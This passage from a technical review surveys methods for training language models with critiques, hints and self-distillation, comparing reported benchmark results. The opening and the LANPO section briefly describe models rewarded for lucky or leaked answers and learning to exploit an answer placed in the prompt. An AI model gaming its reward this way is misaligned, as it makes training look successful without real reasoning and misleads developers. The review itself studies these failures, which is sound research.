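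The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky or leaked answer scores the same as one supported by reasoning. One of the printed revisions for Knights and Knaves identifies all five people correctly, yet none of its 14 steps tests an assignment. It mentions that a truth table could help, but gives the answer without drawing one. With a reward of 1 for the answer, training would also make this empty reasoning more likely.

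### Revising only after every attempt fails

Critiques and revisions cost extra computation, so it makes sense to use them where the reward gives no gradient. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They asked it to revise those answers with three kinds of critique:

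| Critique | Questions solved after revision |
|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.05% |
| The same, plus the correct final answer | 6.88% |
| Step-by-step evaluation | 55.37% |

Giving the model the final answer didn't help. Apparently it needed feedback on where its reasoning had gone wrong, and it hadn't learned to copy an answer it couldn't derive.

In Critique-GRPO, the model answers each question several times during training. If any answer is correct, the trainer skips the revision stage. If all fail, the model revises them, and the trainer adds a few of the revisions to the original answers, choosing correct ones first. If it adds one correct revision to eight failed answers, the average reward is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failed answer gets −0.11. The update uses only the question as the prompt.

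In place of an importance weight, Zhang and colleagues pass each revised token's probability $\pi$ through a shaping function:

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \gamma}, \qquad \nabla_\theta f(\pi) = \frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$$

The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the gradient gets a factor of 0.14 for a token with 2% probability and 0.08 for one with 98% probability. If the update used $\pi$ itself, the factors would be 0.02 and 0.98. The shaping function thus shifts weight from tokens the model already tends to write to less familiar ones in the revision. The factor falls again for extremely unlikely tokens, to 0.01 at 0.1% probability.

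They trained on 4,000 mathematics problems and report average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| GRPO without KL penalty or normalisation | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, with the correct answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
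| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

More than 40% of the gain over the better version of GRPO remains when the critique contains only the word "incorrect". That word adds little information, because only failed attempts are revised. This part of the gain probably comes from extra attempts at hard questions and from the shaping function.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B supports the same conclusion. Removing the KL penalty and normalisation added 1.5 points, training on one random revision added 0.6, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and the shaping function added 3.1. The shaping function acts only on revisions, so its contribution depends on the critiques. But 2.2 of its 3.1 points come from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition alone, where the model solved 7 more of the 40 problems.

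Zhang and colleagues give better evidence than Song and colleagues that the gains don't simply come from a stronger critic. The 47.1 in the table is the average with step-by-step critiques from OpenAI's GPT-4o. With critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write them, the average was 48.0. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1 when it criticised its own answers, almost the same as with GPT-4o. The timing of the revisions also mattered. Running GRPO to the end and then fine-tuning on successful revisions of the remaining failures gave only 43.2 on Qwen2.5-7B.

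### Combining several failed attempts

One failed attempt may contain a correct step that another lacks. Among the coding agent's eight failures, one might include a correct search call, and another might make the right edit to the wrong version of a function. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt and have the model write a new group of answers from it.

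GOLF uses these revisions when the first group's average reward is below $1/N$, which with rewards of 0 and 1 means every attempt failed. The trainer then replaces one random failure with a random successful revision, if there is one, so a group of eight failures that gave no learning signal now contains one success. GOLF keeps a token-level importance ratio between the original prompt and the combined one, but softens it with the same kind of shaping function. It also trains the model on the revision task, using GRPO on the second group.

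Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on chat and writing, where no program can check the answer, using a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model for both rewards and critiques. On Llama-3.1-8B, GOLF averaged 50.2 across six measures, compared with 40.9 for Critique-GRPO and 39.9 for GRPO with rewards from pairwise comparisons. Almost half of its lead over Critique-GRPO comes from its length-corrected win rate of 69.7% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. However, the accompanying learning curves show a 12.7% relative improvement over GRPO on this measure, which would put GOLF's win rate near 49%. Its average would then be about 46.7, still the highest but by much less. On Qwen3-8B, GOLF led the strongest alternative by 2.2 points.

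For mathematics and instruction following, they compared the methods on Qwen3-8B:

| Test | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.0 | 37.9 | 41.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 35.7 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 84.8 | 85.6 | 87.8 |

In this comparison, Critique-GRPO was no better than GRPO at mathematics. The critiques gave the correct answer but did not evaluate the solution step by step. This is the weaker form of critique, but Zhang and colleagues had still reported a gain of 2.5 points over GRPO with it. The AIME and AMC tests are small, and Huang and colleagues averaged over eight answers per problem, so their figures are probably less noisy.

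In mathematics, GOLF seems to benefit more from the other failed attempts than from the critiques. Leaving the other attempts out of the prompt lowered the average by 6.6%, and leaving out the critiques lowered it by 4.9%. In chat, leaving out the critiques caused the larger drop (18.9%, against 12.2% for the other attempts), presumably because they contained more than a correct answer. Also in chat, inserting revisions only into low-reward groups did 27% better than always inserting one, and training on revisions within the reinforcement learning group did 37% better than fine-tuning on them.

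On programming problems, where the feedback consists of runtime errors and failed tests, GOLF solved 47.7% and GRPO solved 44.1%. Hübotter and colleagues' method, which uses the same kind of feedback to train individual tokens, solved 47.5%.

Huang and colleagues describe GOLF as 2.2 times as sample-efficient as GRPO in chat, but they measure efficiency in training steps. Each GOLF step also includes writing and scoring a second group of answers, so the saving in computation is smaller.

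### Leaked answers and irrelevant examples

Text in the prompt can also make training look better than it is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, tested two simple additions to GRPO. When they put the correct answer to a problem in its prompt, training accuracy rose sharply, but test accuracy was no better than with plain GRPO because the model had learned to exploit the answer. When the prompt instead contained correct solutions to other problems, the model often ignored them. This didn't beat plain GRPO either, even though such examples had helped the same model at test time without any training.

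The method uses language to guide exploration but only the numerical reward to optimise the model. The model reviews its own earlier attempts without being told whether they were right, which is meant to prevent leaks. It also condenses past solutions to other problems into general principles and common pitfalls, and the software retrieves these summaries only from sufficiently similar problems. Before this training, a short round of fine-tuning on 3,000 examples from another model, DeepSeek-V3, teaches the model to write and use this material. By default, the model receives the material in half of its training attempts and only the problem in the rest.

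Unlike the other updates, LANPO's raises or lowers $\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$, where $c$ is the added text, so the model trains on the same prompt it sampled from. This avoids the mismatch that made importance weights necessary, but training on an attempt written with help directly teaches the model only how to answer with help. Any improvement at answering without help has to come from the shared weights and from the attempts that start from the problem alone. Two-turn GRPO has the same limitation.

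The gains without added text at test time are accordingly modest. On four mathematics tests, Li and colleagues report these averages:

| Text added during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 42.8 | 62.3 |
| Own earlier attempts | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Principles from other problems | 44.7 | 64.9 |
| Both | 44.1 | 62.9 |

Using both kinds of text worked less well than using either alone. The average of 44.3 comes from a run in which three-quarters of the attempts included added text, compared with 43.6 when half did. The models also became good at using such text. The score of the 14-billion-parameter model trained on its own earlier attempts rose from 64.0 to 67.8 when it could review and correct its first answer.

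The evidence that irrelevant examples do harm is mixed. When tested on the problems alone, the smaller model averaged 45.6 without the similarity filter and 44.7 with it. The filter helped only when the model could also look up principles during the test, raising the average from 46.4 to 47.4.

### Feedback that can't contain the answer

It is hard to separate useful criticism from leaked solutions in mathematics. In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to product recommendations, where this is easier. Their model reads a list of items an Amazon customer has reviewed and predicts the next one. A second language model, playing the customer, reads the customer's past reviews and other people's reviews of the suggested item, then writes a rating and a short review. It never sees which item the customer chose next, so it can't leak the answer.

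In one example, the customer's history consists of fantasy adventures such as *The Hobbit*, and the model suggests *Twilight*. The simulated customer gives it two stars out of five and asks for less romance and more adventure. The model then suggests *The Lightning Thief*. The reward depends on whether a suggestion matches the customer's actual next item, and it penalises wrong items to which the model assigns high probability. The trainer pools eight original and eight revised suggestions and updates the model on the original prompt, applying the shaping function to the revised ones.

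For phones and accessories, the correct item was among the model's top ten suggestions in 5.25% of cases, compared with 4.77% for a model trained from the same checkpoint on rewards alone. The figures were 2.79% and 2.47% for baby products, and 6.23% and 5.87% for books. Training took 1.47 times as long.

Chen and colleagues also varied the feedback on the phone dataset. Their version without feedback trained on the same number of suggestions, so extra attempts can't explain the differences. Reducing the feedback to "I like it" or "I do not like it" worked about as well as giving no feedback. This fits the result of Song and colleagues' correctness-only test and strengthens the suspicion that the gain from the bare word "incorrect" in Critique-GRPO came from extra attempts.

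Misleading feedback made performance worse than with no feedback, both when the review came from a randomly chosen other customer and when a less accurate simulator wrote it. The reward marks the resulting suggestions as wrong, but they still take up half of each group, so the model has fewer good suggestions to learn from.

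## Using the model that has read the feedback as a token-by-token teacher

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, gives the model feedback on an answer it has already written, and the model then recomputes the probability of each token in that answer. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the recomputed ones. Unlike training on revised answers, SDPO does not require generating a second answer after the feedback arrives.

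### Rescoring an attempt

The model first makes a group of attempts at a task without feedback. For each attempt, the trainer builds a longer prompt that contains the task and ends with an instruction to solve it correctly. The prompt can also include a successful attempt from the same group and the error output from the current attempt. The trainer places the original attempt after this prompt as the model's response and computes the next-token probabilities at every position. The model with the longer prompt is the teacher, and the same model with only the task is the student.

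With $x$ for the task, $f$ for the feedback and $y$ for the attempt, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

The operator sg (stop-gradient) treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. Without it, training could lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. The gradient is a policy gradient in which every candidate token $v$ at every position has its own advantage:

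$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose that, in the coding agent's failed search call, the error message lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 98% to 10% and raises the comma's from 2% to 90%. The bracket's advantage is then −2.28 and the comma's is +3.81. The two versions of the model agree on the tool's name and the search query, so the advantages there are close to zero. The student can't use the error message when it writes the bracket, because the message comes after the call in the transcript, but the teacher has it in the prompt from the start.

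The update is also much larger than GRPO's. This loss raises the comma's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by 0.119 per unit of step size, while GRPO raises it by 0.0076 in a group with one success in eight. GRPO's update is small because the failed attempt's advantage is only −0.38 and the model is almost certain of the bracket. In a group of eight failures, GRPO doesn't change the logit. SDPO raises the comma's probability even if the agent never sampled a comma there, because the loss compares whole distributions.

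In a real example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to `n`, and it wrote a correct one. The feedback was "Don't include n." Rescoring changed the probabilities mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range, although the feedback contained no code.

Rescoring takes little time compared with generating text. To save memory, the trainer compares the student and teacher on only the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position, plus one term for all the rest. When the teacher used the student's latest weights, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A teacher with frozen weights gave 48.8%, and two kinds of teacher that followed the student slowly gave 49.3% and 50.6%.

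### Results with error messages and without them

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% accuracy. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The feedback consisted of runtime errors and failed tests. Training and evaluation used the same problems, with half of the tests held back during training, so the result mainly shows how quickly a model learns a fixed set of problems. Fine-tuning on successful answers that the initial teacher wrote, a simple form of learning from revised answers, reached 42.7%.

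Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher read:

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Successful attempt from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding error output to a teacher prompt that contained a successful attempt left the teacher's accuracy almost unchanged but improved the student by 5.7 points, so a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it teaches. Including the failed attempt in the prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it.

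Many tasks return only a score. On these, SDPO can still use successful attempts, identified by their reward, as feedback for failed ones. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% this way, against 66.6% for GRPO. Most of the lead comes from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Across the other nine, SDPO averaged 68.9% and GRPO 67.9%.

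Hübotter and colleagues tested whether SDPO can learn from error messages alone, without successful attempts, by training the model on individual programming problems that it almost never solved. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. On most of the hard problems they tested, the initial teacher solved nothing even with feedback. It could still improve the student, perhaps because avoiding one error is easier than writing a whole solution. The set is small, though, and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

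SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One would expect this, since SDPO relies on how well the model understands its prompt.

### A loss that doesn't measure reward

The SDPO loss is zero when the student matches the teacher, even if the teacher is wrong. If an error message raised the teacher's probability for an incorrect argument name, such as `max_lines`, training would teach the student that name, and a reward of 0 on the next attempt wouldn't directly counteract it. The reward is used only to mark some attempts as correct solutions in the teacher's prompt. Hübotter and colleagues therefore describe SDPO's advantages as biased with respect to expected reward, while GRPO's are unbiased but noisier.

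They tried a weighted sum of the two:

$$A = \lambda A^{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda)A^{\text{SDPO}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the sum did much better than SDPO alone on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which presumably interpreted feedback unreliably. It did slightly worse than SDPO alone on Qwen3-8B.

### A reward on every turn and a hint on some

OpenClaw-RL, the system that Wang and colleagues released in March 2026 to train agents on the replies they receive, keeps the reward and the teacher as separate terms in one loss. For each token $i$,

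$$L_i = w_{\text{RL}}\,L_i^{\text{GRPO}} + w_{\text{OPD}}\,L_i^{\text{OPD}}$$

OPD stands for on-policy distillation, and both weights are 1 by default. The first term uses the judge's majority vote, so every scored turn contributes to it. The second term applies only to turns where the judge wrote a hint, which goes into the teacher's prompt.

If the judge votes −1 on the malformed search call, the reward term makes every token of the call less likely, including the correct tool name. The hint "include `num_lines`" mostly affects the bracket token. With both signals, the agent can learn which part of a bad turn to change when there is a hint, and can still learn from the reward when there isn't.

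The judge can write several hints for the same reply, and a bad one can destabilise training. OpenClaw-RL therefore rescores the agent's response under each candidate hint $h$. At each position, it counts how many of the student's $k$ most likely tokens are also among the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens:

$$O[h,i] = \big|\,\text{top-}k(\text{student})_i \cap \text{top-}k(\text{teacher with } h)_i\,\big|$$

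It then picks the hint with the largest total over the response, or the best hint at each position. The rule favours hints that reorder the agent's existing options, such as the bracket and the comma. A hint that shifts the teacher towards entirely different text would produce huge gaps in log-probability. But a hint that changes nothing would have perfect overlap, so the selection also depends on the judge to reject empty hints.

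Wang and colleagues then limit the remaining gaps. For each of the student's top $k$ tokens,

$$A_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v),\,-C,\,C\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the student at the time of sampling and $w_v$ is its probability for $v$, rescaled so that the $k$ weights add up to 1. At $C = 1$, the gaps of −2.28 for the bracket and +3.81 for the comma become −1 and +1. The push on the comma's logit falls from 0.119 to 0.039, which is still about five times GRPO's. In an experiment with tool calls, responses kept getting longer when the outcome reward had too little influence. By the end, half of them ran into the length limit without clipping, and a fifth did with it.

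### How many sessions users need

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users, played by a language model. A student wants homework answers without bold text, lists or other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wants grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wants warm phrases such as "well done!" The opening message of each session doesn't mention these preferences. The measure is how many sessions it takes until the agent's first reply satisfies the user three times in a row, averaged over five trials with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

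| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only (distillation) | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (external memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (external memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training on hints alone was by far the slowest method, but adding hints to the reward saved about four sessions when the users shared a model. With separate models, the combined method was only about as fast as the two memory tools, which leave the weights unchanged. For the student, Mem0 was faster than the combined method (13.4 sessions against 19.2).

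The gain also depends on choosing good hints. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the agent needed 12.5 sessions when the system chose hints by overlap, 16.1 when it chose them at random, and 15.8 with GRPO alone. Comparing too few tokens also erased the benefit. With the smaller model, the agent needed 20.2 sessions when the system compared only the two most likely tokens, and 10.3 when it compared the four most likely. A developer who adds a distillation term without these precautions could easily end up with a method slower than GRPO.

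A program can detect all three preferences from the surface of a reply, so these results are about learning a style. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on tool use and mathematics, and their learning curves show better performance with the combined loss than with rewards alone. In mathematics, the judge could read the correct answer while writing its hints. It was instructed not to reveal the solution, but the hints may still have contained more information than ordinary feedback would.

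### Sending successes and failures to different losses

Every token in OpenClaw-RL can receive both losses. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each attempt to one of them. Failed attempts go to SDPO if there is something for the teacher to read, and all other attempts go to GRPO.

Li and colleagues found that SDPO learned quickly and then often collapsed. Part of the cause seems to be how it handles correct attempts. When an attempt is correct, the teacher reads a different correct attempt, and the loss pulls the student from one valid solution towards another without increasing the reward. Training only on failures kept most of SDPO's benefit, while training only on successes made accuracy worse. The teacher's predictions also became less certain over time, so they give each position a weight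 proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. This reduces the influence of positions where the teacher's predictions are less certain.

The table shows the average of five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, which started at 49.5%. Each figure uses the best result within the time limit.

| Method | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
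| SDPO | 64.8% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Routing | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.4% |

Routing needs no fixed weight between the distillation and GRPO losses. Most attempts fail at first, so distillation dominates early, and GRPO takes over as the model improves. In these experiments, the teacher read only successful attempts from the same group, so a group of eight failures went to GRPO and contributed nothing to training. Letting the teacher read error messages as well could have prevented this.

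A more cautious design keeps GRPO's advantage $A_i$ and uses the teacher only to distribute it over the tokens:

$$\tilde A_{i,t} = A_i\,w_{i,t}$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ is positive and grows with the gap between teacher and student. Because it is positive, only the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, so a misleading error message can't reverse the direction of the update. In the failed search call, most of the −0.38 would fall on the bracket. An all-failure group still gives the agent no training signal, because any weight times zero is zero.

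### Early choices and later disagreement

SDPO compares student and teacher at each position of an attempt, but it treats the attempt itself as given. The student's choices also determine which situations it gets into. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, point out that the full gradient of the expected loss has a second term:

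$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\sum_{\tau \ge t} D_\tau\Big]$$

Here $D_t$ is the divergence between student and teacher at position $t$, and $s_t$ is everything before that position. The second term, which SDPO leaves out, discourages choices that lead to later disagreement.

They show the harm this can do in a problem with two steps and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. The reward is 1 if the first action is *b* and 0 otherwise. The student and the teacher both initially choose the first action uniformly at random. After *b* or *c*, they also agree on the second action. After *a*, the teacher gives the three actions probabilities of 0.25, 0.73 and 0.02, which the student can't match because its design forces it to give *b* and *c* the same probability.

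At the first step, student and teacher agree, so SDPO's gradient is zero there and the student keeps choosing *b* a third of the time. The full gradient accounts for the disagreement after *a*, so it lowers the probability of *a* to 1/5, which leaves 2/5 each for *b* and *c*. The average reward is 1/3 with SDPO's local update and 2/5 with the full gradient.

The teacher in this example also scores 1/3. The full gradient does better only because the action with the later disagreement happens to be bad. If *a* earned the reward instead, the same update would lower the student's score from 1/3 to 1/5. The example also assumes that the teacher gives no signal about the first action, whereas SDPO's teacher has read feedback on the whole attempt. If a reviewer tells the coding agent it should have searched before editing, the teacher can directly disagree with the first edit. The objection applies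 when the feedback describes a late symptom and the teacher can't trace it to an early choice.

Agrawal and colleagues have a second example, about the direction of the KL divergence. The teacher earns more than the student on average, yet a small step towards it under SDPO's loss lowers the student's reward. Their alternative is cross-entropy, $-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$, which raises each action in proportion to the teacher's probability. The last two columns give the change per unit of step size:

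| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with SDPO's KL | Change with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | – | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

SDPO's loss reacts most strongly to the mediocre action, which the student overuses by a factor of nine, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad action. If training continues and the teacher stays fixed, the student's reward falls to about 0.23 and then climbs to the teacher's 0.325. In practice, the teacher changes and training stops at some point, so the drop may matter.

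Their method, DistIL, combines cross-entropy with the term for later disagreement. After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, respectively. DistIL differs from SDPO in both the divergence and the gradient, so these results don't show which change helped. SDPO beat GRPO on both tasks even though it lacks the guarantee.

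### Shorter reasoning, and sometimes worse

Models trained with SDPO write much less. On chemistry questions, Hübotter and colleagues got responses up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's, with higher accuracy. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also found shorter responses on mathematics, but accuracy fell. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and then trained on about 14,000 problems. GRPO raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 54.7 to 56.0, while SDPO with full solutions in the teacher's prompt lowered it by about 40%.

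A model that can read the solution has no reason to doubt itself. Kim and colleagues gave the same model 100 difficult problems and counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

| Text in the prompt | Average score | Tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

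They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the full solution in view, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 20.2. With 800 correct responses written without help, it fell only to 51.0. The responses written with the solution in view were shorter, and they taught the model to proceed as if it already knew the answer. The coding agent could pick up the same habit. A teacher that has read about the missing argument doesn't need to write "wait, let me check what this tool requires", so the student would learn to skip that check on unfamiliar tools too.

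Kim and colleagues tested whether the words themselves matter by penalising them during ordinary GRPO training. Responses became shorter and accuracy dropped, though less than with SDPO.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied models that write long reasoning before they answer. All five lost accuracy after training with a teacher that had read the solution, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, they also compared other teachers on three mathematics competitions:

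| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| The model itself with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher stopped helping only when it could read the solution, so distillation itself wasn't the problem. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. The harm also depended on how long the model could think. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before training or better. They fell behind only at 32,000 tokens or more, so a developer who tests only with a short limit could miss the harm.

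Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, traced the lost words of doubt to the positions where the student was least certain. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 38.1% to 33.9%, and its words of doubt from 10.3 to 7.9 per thousand tokens. When they switched off the distillation loss at the more uncertain half of the positions, the words returned to 10.7 per thousand, but accuracy stayed at 33.9%. Preserving expressions of doubt is therefore not enough. Peng and colleagues think the student also missed the teacher's corrections at those positions. (On a test of 30 problems, a change of 4.2 points is little more than one problem.)

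### Replies to the reasoning objection

Kim and colleagues also offer a partial defence of the method. The chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, and LiveCodeBench tests the model on its training problems, so a model can do well on both without checking its work. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. At 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO. An agent that uses the same few tools every day is closer to the chemistry case than one that has to handle unfamiliar software.

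Other researchers have changed the target. Peng and colleagues mix the teacher's distribution with that of the untrained model:

$$\pi^* = U\,\pi_{\text{base}} + (1-U)\,\pi_T$$

The weight $U$ rises where the student is uncertain and the teacher strongly disfavours the token the student wrote. Using this weight improved average accuracy by up to 4.1 points over standard self-distillation, although some of the gain may only recover what the standard method had lost. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the teacher's internal activations so that it reconsiders more and refers less to the solution in its prompt. The resulting students regained the original rate of reconsideration and were more accurate than students trained with standard self-distillation. They also stopped referring to a solution they had never seen. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) observed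 the same problem in students that wrote "the given solution" when the prompt contained only a question.

Turning off long reasoning during training can also avoid the damage. Kaur and colleagues' Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy that way (59.1% before, 59.0% after), and Peng and colleagues' smaller model improved to 42.2% with a teacher that still reasoned at length. That gain may have little to do with the teacher seeing the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained students to answer without long reasoning, using teachers in reasoning mode. Students whose teacher saw only the problem beat those whose teacher also saw the solution by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at three model sizes. In that setting, much of what looks like learning from extra information is a model learning from its own long reasoning.

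Even irrelevant text can change the teacher's training signal. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) put the solution to an unrelated problem in the prompt and found a clear shift. A large gap between teacher and student therefore does not prove that the teacher learned anything from the feedback. As with feedback modelling, a fair test would include feedback from another task.

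Most of these failures involve worked solutions to mathematics problems, and an error message reveals much less. It also often names the mistake, which matters because the teacher can't reason before it rescores. For example, "Missing required argument `num_lines`" points to the bracket. If the message were "Two tests failed", the teacher would have to find the faulty line without reasoning first, and *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier evidence that locating an error can take explicit reasoning.

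Evidence from agents is mixed. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent with successful attempts as feedback. The teacher answered better than the student, but the student's gains didn't last. The student fell into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question, and on such text the teacher's probabilities carried almost no information. A teacher updated slowly toward the student did eventually improve the agent, after an initial decline. But in mathematics, Kim and colleagues had found that the loss of doubt was worse with even a slowly updated teacher than with a frozen one.

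*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra text on three agent benchmarks. The useful kinds produced a strong signal at the steps where the student went wrong, whether or not they were the kinds that helped the teacher most. Combining useful text with GRPO sped up early learning and could beat GRPO alone. But text that stayed the same throughout training could become redundant as the student improved, and it encouraged overfitting on small datasets.

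## Placing feedback at the right step of a long task

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one attempt, and the feedback may concern only one of them. If the teacher's input covers the whole attempt, it includes what happened after each call, so the teacher may evaluate an early action using information the agent couldn't have had at the time.

The reward is even less precise. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that isn't available, reads "Tool not found" and then makes valid calls. One error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. If the attempt succeeds, GRPO makes the bad call more likely.

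### A teacher that reads a full demonstration

Showing the teacher a successful attempt at the same task can make it better informed. Hübotter and colleagues found that this helped when the model answered in a single response. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from a customer played by a language model. In the retail version, the agent processes returns, exchanges and order changes, and the final state of the shop's database determines success. At every turn, the teacher read a complete demonstration by another model and then rescored what the student had written.

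With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, success on the retail tasks fell from 27.2% to 22.5%. That drop is only about 1.6 standard errors, since the test had 115 tasks with four attempts at each, but success also fell on the airline tasks and in the online shop WebShop. A 30-billion-parameter model got worse on all three benchmarks too.

Liu and colleagues think the teacher rewarded actions for matching the demonstration, even when they didn't fit the student's situation. Suppose that in a demonstration of the bug fix, the agent finds the faulty function on its second turn and edits it on its third. A student that has found nothing by its third turn should keep searching. But the teacher, which was shown the edit, may still reward editing at that point, and the student would then learn to change files it hasn't located. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the demonstrations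 also reflected another model's habits.

### A diagnosis for each turn

Their alternative, HINT, summarizes the finished attempt for the teacher. The agent makes one attempt at each task. The same model then reads the whole attempt and its outcome, and writes a short diagnosis of each turn, with a corrected action if it can produce one. When the teacher rescores a turn, its prompt contains the history up to that point, the tool's reply, the final outcome and the diagnosis of that turn, but not the agent's later actions. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities on the turns that have a diagnosis.

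The table shows success rates for the smaller model. Liu and colleagues trained it separately on retail tasks and WebShop, and used the airline tasks only to test the retail agent.

| Training | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Teacher reads a demonstration | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher reads the tool's reply | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Imitation of the corrected actions | 29.1% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
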